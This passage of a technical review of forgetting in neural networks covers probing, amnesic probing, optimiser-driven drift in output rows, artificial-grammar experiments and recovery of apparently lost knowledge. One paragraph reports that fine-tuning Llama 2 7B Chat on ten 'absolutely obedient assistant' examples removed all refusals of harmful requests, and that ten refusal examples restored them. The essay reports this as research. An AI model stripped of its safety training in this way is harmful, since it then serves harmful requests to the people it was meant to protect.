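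The rule that selected the sentences agreed with the probe's labels only 89% of the time, so the selection probably included some sentences in other tenses. Ravichander and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on strings of the letters *a* and *b*, with a task that depended only on the first letter of each string. They inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe did worse when the network had fewer hidden units. A network with spare capacity evidently keeps information that its task doesn't require, and BERT could keep information about news topics through its training on reviews in the same way.

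The prediction of a linear output layer depends only on differences between class scores, and with 33 classes those differences depend on at most 32 directions in feature space. BERT's features have 768 dimensions, so at least 736 directions have no effect on the prediction. If a probe can detect a topic only from those directions, the classifier cannot use that information. If the probe can detect it from the other 32, the information affects the class scores, but the classifier still gives the wrong answer.

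Ravulapalli and Chadha give a minimal example of this second situation. Let the correct class $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let the model's scores be 0 for class 0 and $Z - 2$ for class 1. The model always answers 0 because the score for class 1 is always negative, but that score is −2 when the correct class is 0 and −1 when it is 1. A probe on the features gives the correct class for every example the model gets wrong, and so does a decoder given only the scores.

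They therefore suggest fitting one decoder to the features and another to the scores. On 193 errors of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, both decoders did poorly, with 14% accuracy for the features and 18% for the scores, so the features had no detectable advantage. Each decoder had only 20 training examples per class, so the test could easily have missed a difference. A continual learning study would have far more data. The task-incremental test is already a crude decoder for the scores, since it picks an answer from the old task's scores alone.

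In larger language models, the information can also remain while the way the model uses it changes. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with versions post-trained to act as assistants. When asked whether a German text was written by a human or an AI, the models often ranked the texts in the wrong order, although probes separated them well. Post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference on average, but probes trained on the base models transferred to the post-trained models' representations of the text with little loss.

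Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers until post-training fixed the problem. A readout can therefore get better or worse while the probe score stays the same.

Laubrock also swapped internal states between checkpoints. From the middle layers upwards, swapping the states at positions after the text transferred the change in answers, but swapping the states of the text itself did not. In one of the two models traced on the authorship task, the text's states did contribute at lower layers, so the representation had changed somewhat.

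### Removing information from BERT

A direct test of use is to remove the information and see what the model can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's features just before its word-prediction layer. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property and removed the directions that the probe used. For a single direction with unit vector $w$, the operation is

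$$h \leftarrow h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

They then fitted another probe to what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT could see the words it had to predict, and its accuracy with intact features was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After random removal |
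|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the damage to word prediction from removing information about it. Probes found phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not harm word prediction, while removing part-of-speech information harmed it severely.

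The phrase result holds only for that layer and that task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%, so BERT may use this information slightly.

A drop in the model's performance after a property is removed can also be misleading, because the removed directions may carry other information too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may rely partly on features of the main task even when the property's own features would give it 100% accuracy. This can happen when the property and the main task are correlated in just a few hard examples, because the main-task features let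 the probe separate those examples by a wider margin.

For example, suppose a classifier uses only the sign of the first feature, and the property is in the second. A probe contaminated by the first feature has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing that direction turns the input $(1, 2)$ into $(-0.32, 0.24)$. The first feature has changed sign, so the classifier now gets the input wrong, although it never used the property.

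Elazar and colleagues partly checked this by giving the model the removed label back as an extra input and retraining its last layer. Accuracy recovered to 93% or more for all but one of the properties in the table, so for those properties the missing label was enough to explain most of the damage. Accuracy returned to only 74% for the remaining property, which had 41 grammatical relations and had required removing 738 of the 768 directions.

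Mean projection and LEACE are newer methods that remove less than the original amnesic probing procedure. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that the original procedure did less damage than random removal in two of three cases, which makes its results hard to interpret. The newer methods did not have this problem, and the models also recovered better when given the label back.

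Removal is an awkward test for forgotten tasks because the model may already be failing them. If BERT gets every news article wrong, removing the topic information cannot lower its score. Removal could still show whether BERT uses that information for the review task, which would help explain why the information survives.

For the forgotten task itself, strengthening the information is the better experiment. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed Pythia-1.4B's internal state towards the answer a probe had decoded. This corrected 174 of the finished model's 271 errors, while random pushes of the same size corrected 21. The later layers can evidently respond to that direction, but the experiment doesn't show that they rely on it without the intervention.

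### Recovery from a few examples

Another measure is how quickly a model can relearn an old task. It falls between observed accuracy, which allows no new examples, and a probe fitted to a full training set. In Davari and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, classifying by class means from five labelled images per class gave 48.0% accuracy on the first task, while the plainly fine-tuned network reached 20.8% with its own classifier.

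The two encoders were trained with different losses, so the 27-point difference cannot be attributed to the five images per class alone. The encoder that scored 20.8% was trained with cross-entropy, while the other's loss pulled images of the same class together, which suits classification by class means. Isolating the effect of the examples would require computing class means on the cross-entropy encoder as well.

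Recovery also depends on how compact the classes are. The average of five images has a fifth of the variance of a single image, so a class's estimated mean becomes less reliable if later training spreads the class out. Slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that the classes have merged.

Fast recovery is not necessarily a sign of memory, because a good encoder makes many classes easy to learn from five images, including classes it has never trained on. To control for this, researchers can give the same five images per class to an exclusion baseline, the network that skipped the task. If the baseline scored 45%, only 3 of the 48 points would be due to having once learned the task. Researchers can also count how many examples each network needs to reach a given accuracy. If the network that learned the task needs 5 per class and the baseline needs 20, the earlier training has reduced the number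 of examples needed by three quarters.

Class means can't show whether the network still associates a label with its class. If someone consistently swapped the labels "apple" and "bicycle" in the examples and the test, the method would score exactly the same. Retraining the model's own classifier can test for this association. If the classifier relearns the original labels faster than swapped ones, some of the old association has survived in the class vectors or in the way the features fit them. The same question arises when a model that generates text relearns an old task.

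## When the model's output is text

Models that write text don't normally have a separate classifier for each task. To test Pythia on CLINC150, Zheng and colleagues attached an output layer with one vector per class. Pythia's original output layer has one vector, or row, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. It calculates each token's probability $p_t$ from the token's row and the feature vector $h$ at the current position, as a classifier does with its class vectors. The model uses the same rows whether it is naming a news topic, translating a sentence or finishing a line of code.

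Observed accuracy is harder to define when the model's output is text. A model asked for the topic of a football report may write "Sports", write "It's about sports", or continue the report. An exact-match test counts only the first response as correct, while a test that compares the probabilities of four topic names may count all three. The score can therefore change even if the model retains as much information about football as before.

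Palit and colleagues saw this happen when they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on documents stating new facts. Recall of old facts rose slightly at first, although the documents contained none of them. Training on statements of fact had raised the probability of answers relative to other continuations, so the model began to output the correct answer for some old facts where it already ranked that answer first among the possible answers.

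Restricting the possible answers works like the task-incremental test. Even when recall was at its lowest, their two-layer network still ranked the right answer first within its group for most of the facts it could no longer recall.

### Output rows for words missing from the new data

Something similar to classifier drift happens in the shared layer. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained eight open models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) on Korean text. They measured forgetting by how much the models' prediction loss rose on English text and code.

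A token that never occurs in the Korean text still receives a gradient of $p_t h$ at every position, which pushes its row away from the current features. Old class vectors receive the same one-sided push, and it ought to fade as $p_t$ approaches zero. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely prevents the fading. Its step for each weight is

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon},$$

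where $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is its typical size, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, by default $10^{-8}$. If the gradient keeps the same sign and a constant size of $10^{-7}$, the weight still moves at 91% of the full learning rate. With $\epsilon$ at $10^{-4}$, it moves at 0.1%.

Han and colleagues tested whether this drift causes forgetting by freezing parts of the models during training. In five of the six models they tested this way, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting and did not reduce how much Korean the models learned. Freezing input weights with equally small gradients made almost no difference. Raising $\epsilon$ for the output layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight models. (The smallest model forgot so much at its best learning rate that they left it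 out of this range.)

The result depends on the new text. When two Pythia models learned from English instructions, which contain little new vocabulary, freezing the whole output layer reduced forgetting by less than 3%. Freezing the feed-forward layers inside the network reduced it by 28% in one model and 40% in the other, but the models also learned somewhat less.

Han and colleagues tried to repair the output rows after training by removing the movement that the rows of absent tokens had in common, but this recovered less than 5% of the forgetting. Removing the rest of the movement made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse, so part of the change in these rows evidently protects the old abilities. Neither edit uses any old text. Refitting the whole layer on old text, as an experimenter does with a probe, might recover more.

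### Probing without a list of classes

A news probe chooses among four topics, but most knowledge in a language model has no fixed list of possible answers. An experimenter can instead pair each question with an answer and train a probe to classify the answer as right or wrong. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a version that pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, taking the wrong answer from the model's own mistakes where possible. The probe takes as input the features at the last token, from a layer chosen using a development set.

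The method measures the average probability that the probe assigns to correct answers. I would want the same average for wrong answers, because the score would also rise if the probe assigned higher probabilities to all answers.

A probe of this kind tests recognition. The correct answer is already in the input, so the features only have to distinguish it from a wrong one, whereas the model has to generate it from among all possible continuations. The probe may also pick up on odd wording in the wrong answers. A probe trained on the answers without the questions would show how accurately wording alone lets it classify them.

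Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, used right-or-wrong probes on Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned the model on a multiple-choice task with two options, then trained it again on the same questions with randomly chosen answers. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on new questions fell to 50%, the guessing rate. On easy school science questions, it was still 86%. On many tasks, accuracy fell more after training on random answers to a different task than after training on random answers to the same task, which is hard to explain if the training erases knowledge of a particular subject.

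The probes read the fifth layer from the end. Their accuracy barely changed after the random-label training, even on tasks where the model's own answers had become guesses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forgetting is shallow.

This conclusion has two limits. The probes did about as well on the original model, before any fine-tuning, so, as with Pythia on CLINC150, their scores don't show whether the model retained anything it learned from the correct answers. The random-label training also stopped as soon as test accuracy fell below 50%, so on tasks that the model forgot quickly, its features had little time to change. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, make the general point for machine unlearning that a model can stop producing some content while its hidden features still encode it.

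### Refitting the output layer

Another approach keeps the vocabulary as the set of possible answers but retrains the layer that chooses among them. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, fine-tuned BERT on various tasks, froze it, and trained a new word-prediction layer for each of its 12 layers on passages from Wikipedia. They then counted how often each new layer ranked the right word first when completing statements such as "The capital of Germany is".

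This readout is much larger than the linear probes for BERT's classification tasks. It has a nonlinear layer and about 24 million weights, most of them in the rows for 30,000 tokens. But it trains on ordinary text, not on labelled examples of the facts in the test. Some of the Wikipedia passages may state those facts, but every model's readout trains on the same passages, so this should matter less when comparing models.

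Wallat and colleagues found that BERT lost some facts whenever it was fine-tuned. The loss was 53% after training to mark answers in a passage and 35% after training to rank passages by relevance. The models contained about the same amount of factual knowledge up to the sixth layer and differed above it. Even in the original BERT, some facts could be recovered only from layers before the last. The refitted layer completed "Rocky Balboa was born in" with "Philadelphia" at layer 10, but ranked the word only 26th at layer 12.

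Fine-tuning can make all words harder to predict from the features, so a lower score does not always mean that facts were lost. After the refit, the loss on ordinary masked words was 2.12 for the original BERT, 2.93 for a model trained to mark answers, and 3.76 for one trained to find names, so the two fine-tuned models did worse on much more than facts. A BERT trained on word prediction with web passages gives better evidence that facts were lost. Its loss was 1.93, lower than the original's, but it generally completed fewer of the facts.

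### A grammar with deleted rules

Natural text makes it hard to know exactly what a model has learned or which part of that knowledge the new data leave out. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by using an artificial grammar.

Each sequence starts from one of 24 symbols. The symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols, each of which expands into another pair, until the fourth level produces 16 visible tokens. Every symbol has six possible expansions, which are synonyms because they express the same symbol. No two symbols share a pair, so each sequence can be parsed in only one way.

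They trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token in such sequences. Then they deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences that use only the other three. A sequence involves 15 expansions, so the new data cover only one in $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ of the sequences the old grammar allows. The fine-tuning adds no new rules, and nothing in the data explicitly penalises the deleted ones.

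To measure what the model produces, Luo, Lee and colleagues sampled 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint, analysed them with the old grammar and counted how many expansions used a deleted rule. The share started at one half and quickly fell almost to zero. The lowest level fell first and the highest last, with the time for level $\ell$ proportional to

$$m_{\text{keep}}^{\,\ell/2},$$

where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of expansions kept per symbol. With three kept, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below it.

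They explain the order by how strongly each rule affects the visible tokens. Deleting a low-level rule greatly changes the probability of the next token, so the first gradient is large. A higher-level rule affects the tokens through more random choices, which weaken its effect. They acknowledge that this argument strictly covers only the lowest level. A linear approximation of the network, which keeps its features fixed, matched the timing at that level but was too slow at the higher levels.

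To measure what happened inside the model, they took a sequence made from kept rules and replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym. The two versions mean the same thing, so a model that still understands the deleted rule should represent them alike. The similarity is

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(x')\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two versions and $\hat h$ holds the $d$ features at the second-to-last token, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 over the original sequences. It is close to 1 if the synonyms have the same features. For comparison, they also replaced the symbol with a different one, which shows how low $q$ gets when the meaning really changes.

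The linear probe predicts which of the 24 symbols is at a chosen place in the analysis, so random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. It is fitted on kept rules and tested on deleted ones.

Both measures stayed close to 1 long after the model had stopped generating deleted rules, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training.

Like a fixed probe, this one can fail just because the information has changed form. But a further test shows that the change also affected the model's predictions. Luo, Lee and colleagues gave the model sequences whose earlier part used deleted rules but whose last token followed from kept ones. To predict that token well, the model has to interpret the deleted rules but not produce them. Its loss stayed near the theoretical minimum during the long period when $q$ was close to 1, so the model was still using the information then. The loss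 rose when $q$ fell.

### Why one loss takes so much longer

Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute the fast change to a persistent gradient and the slow one to noise. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step, whatever the size of the gradient. If all steps go in the same direction, a weight has moved about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If the directions are random, most of the movement cancels and the typical distance is only $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore

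$$t_{\text{persistent}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

For a distance of 0.01, this gives:

| Learning rate | Steps with a persistent gradient | Steps with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model was fine-tuned at three learning rates $\eta$, from 0.00003 to 0.0003. The curves for generation coincided when plotted against the number of steps times $\eta$, while those for the similarity measure and the probe coincided when plotted against the number of steps times $\eta^2$. Tripling the learning rate therefore makes the model stop generating deleted rules in a third as many steps and lose their representations in a ninth as many.

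In another test, a modified loss ignored any wrong token once the model scored it far below the top one. This removed the pressure to keep suppressing the deleted rules. The rate of deleted rules then settled at a small value instead of falling further, but the probe's accuracy declined exactly as before. This slow decline in accuracy is therefore not just the result of continued suppression.

Pulling the weights back towards their pre-trained values delayed the slow loss, and a strong enough pull kept probe accuracy close to 1 throughout. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, made the loss happen earlier. Neither method changed how soon the model stopped generating deleted rules.

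Differences in learning rate may help to explain why studies of representation forgetting disagree. The image network that forgot so much on MiniImageNet trained at a hundred times the learning rate of Pythia's encoder on CLINC150. If noise were the only cause of forgetting and everything else were equal, the loss would come ten thousand times sooner, because its speed would depend on the square of the learning rate.

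But other conditions also differed, and noise is unlikely to be the only cause when a new task needs different features. The deleted-rule experiment only narrows the data, whereas Luo, Lee and colleagues also replaced the rules of one level with new ones. The model then had to relearn the grammar from that level upwards, and it took longer to recover when the replaced level was lower. A persistent gradient towards new features could destroy old ones much faster than noise could.

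### English, French and Python

In the next experiment, Luo, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on documents that switch at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped generating French well before step 100.

One test of whether the model could still represent French compared its features for real sentences with its features for the same sentences with their middle words shuffled. The features of French sentences and their shuffled versions became much more alike only after step 100, which suggests that the model was losing its ability to represent French word order and meaning. At about the same time, the model got worse at predicting an English sentence after a French context. Fine-tuning on French alone gave similar results, as did a model trained on English and Turkish.

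The delay is short in terms of data. Each step covers 32,768 tokens, so 100 steps amount to 0.1% of the 3.28 billion pre-training tokens. The English-only fine-tuning used just one random seed, and the tests of the learning rate's effect used only the grammar.

They then fine-tuned two programming models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files rewritten in a uniform format, for example with four spaces instead of tabs for every indentation. The two timescales separated only in limited cases. Formatting is a minor part of what such a model knows, and nearly all Python code looks much the same apart from it, so this is a weak test of whether the pattern holds for larger models.

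### Relearning

If the model retains its French, it should relearn the language quickly. Luo, Lee and colleagues resumed bilingual training from several checkpoints of the English-only run. From the checkpoint at step 100, the model regained its French almost at once. From checkpoints at step 1,000 onwards, it needed almost as much training as a model that had only ever trained on English. This second model serves as an exclusion baseline because it shows how quickly a model learns French after training only on English. Compared with this baseline, the model had lost most of the advantage from having learned French after training on English data equal to 1% of pre-training.

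The grammar shows that relearning time is not a pure measure of retained features. After fine-tuning had suppressed the deleted rules but before the slow loss, the model relearned those on the upper three levels much faster than an untrained network learned them. Yet relearning times had already begun to rise while the linear probe was still close to 100%. Each further step of fine-tuning made the deleted rules less probable, and the model had to undo that first. On the lowest level, where the rules are very easy to learn, relearning always took longer than starting from scratch. (They ran this test on only one network.)

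So slow relearning can mean only that the output has moved a long way from features that are still there.

### Lost facts or lost ways of answering

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* distinguishes a model's knowledge of facts from its ability to answer questions about them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues invented biographies of 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a model on plain statements about 100,000 of these people and then on questions about the same people. In this second stage, which they call Task 0, the model learned how to answer questions but no new facts. Task 1 consisted of questions about 20,000 people the model had never encountered.

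Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of Task 1's 62,500 steps. To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers took checkpoints throughout Task 1, fine-tuned each on half of the Task 0 questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and the checkpoint from the end of Task 1 still recovered to 96%.

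If anything, these numbers understate the gap, because the score of about 10% counts an answer as correct if its first token is right, while the recovered scores require the whole answer to be right.

This is stronger evidence of retained knowledge than a linear probe on news topics can give. A probe can learn to classify news articles from other articles, but a model cannot infer one invented person's birthday from another's, so a model that had never learned the birthdays would still fail after the recovery training. The test cannot show that the model retained the skill from Task 0, because the recovery training teaches that skill again.

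Zheng, Cai and colleagues call the missing part "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a given task. They trace its loss mainly to the lowest layers, including the input embeddings, because the weight changes there point in very different directions for the two tasks. Freezing the input embeddings and the lowest seven layers raised final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to 44%. Replaying 20% of the old questions raised it to 77%, still well below the 96% reached in the recovery test.

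The data could explain why the lower layers are worth examining here, even though much of the forgetting in the experiments with Korean was in the output rows. Both biography tasks presumably use much the same vocabulary, and on English instructions, too, most of the forgetting in Pythia was outside the output layer.

Their evidence from real models is less clear. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that present it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten other harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, brought the share back to about 99%. The model may have kept its safety training, or ten refusals may be enough to teach a model to refuse, since one that refused every request would score 100%. It would help to train a model without safety training on the same ten refusals, and to check that the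 recovered model still answers harmless requests.

They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight tasks in sequence. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero, then recovered while the model trained on a different task. The later task is unlikely to have retaught the lost material from scratch, so at least part of such a drop must come from how the model answers.

### Changing the prompt

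A different prompt can sometimes bring back a lost ability without any training. Palit and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kotha and colleagues as evidence. Because the weights stay the same, any ability that returns must come from the existing model or from the prompt.

When a fine-tuned model fails on one prompt but succeeds on another, the success may not come from the old ability. Suppose the model no longer answers "What is the capital of Australia?" but still completes "The capital of Australia is" correctly. It has kept the fact and lost only one way of retrieving it. Now suppose it no longer gives the product of two numbers directly but gets it right when told to work step by step. It may be calculating an answer that it used to recall, so its success doesn't show that the original association survived. If the prompt includes worked examples, the model may also be learning the task from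 them. Giving the same prompt to a model that never had the ability would show how much the prompt contributes.

If a prompt fails to bring back an old behaviour, that is weak evidence that the model has lost what it learned. Luo, Lee and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence from the old grammar that used deleted rules, and let it write the second half. The model still interpreted the deleted rules correctly in most cases, but it used almost only kept rules in its continuation.

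### Recovery without old examples

In the biography experiments of Palit and colleagues, recall of old facts partly returned while the model trained only on new ones. They trace this to normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales every feature vector to a fixed length. If the part of a vector that identifies a fact has length 1 and the shift that all the vectors share early in fine-tuning has length 3, rescaling leaves the identifying part at

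$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.32$$

of its former size. This drowns out the old facts. It also gets in the way of the new ones once the model has learned their individual answers, so further training reduces the shift, and some of the old facts become readable again.

Their experiments with OLMo 2 1B show that such a recovery depends on the new data. When the model learned about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. When it learned which companies make various real products, recall did not recover. The kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training does not reverse it. But removing the main direction of each weight update restored most of the old facts that this model had stopped recalling.
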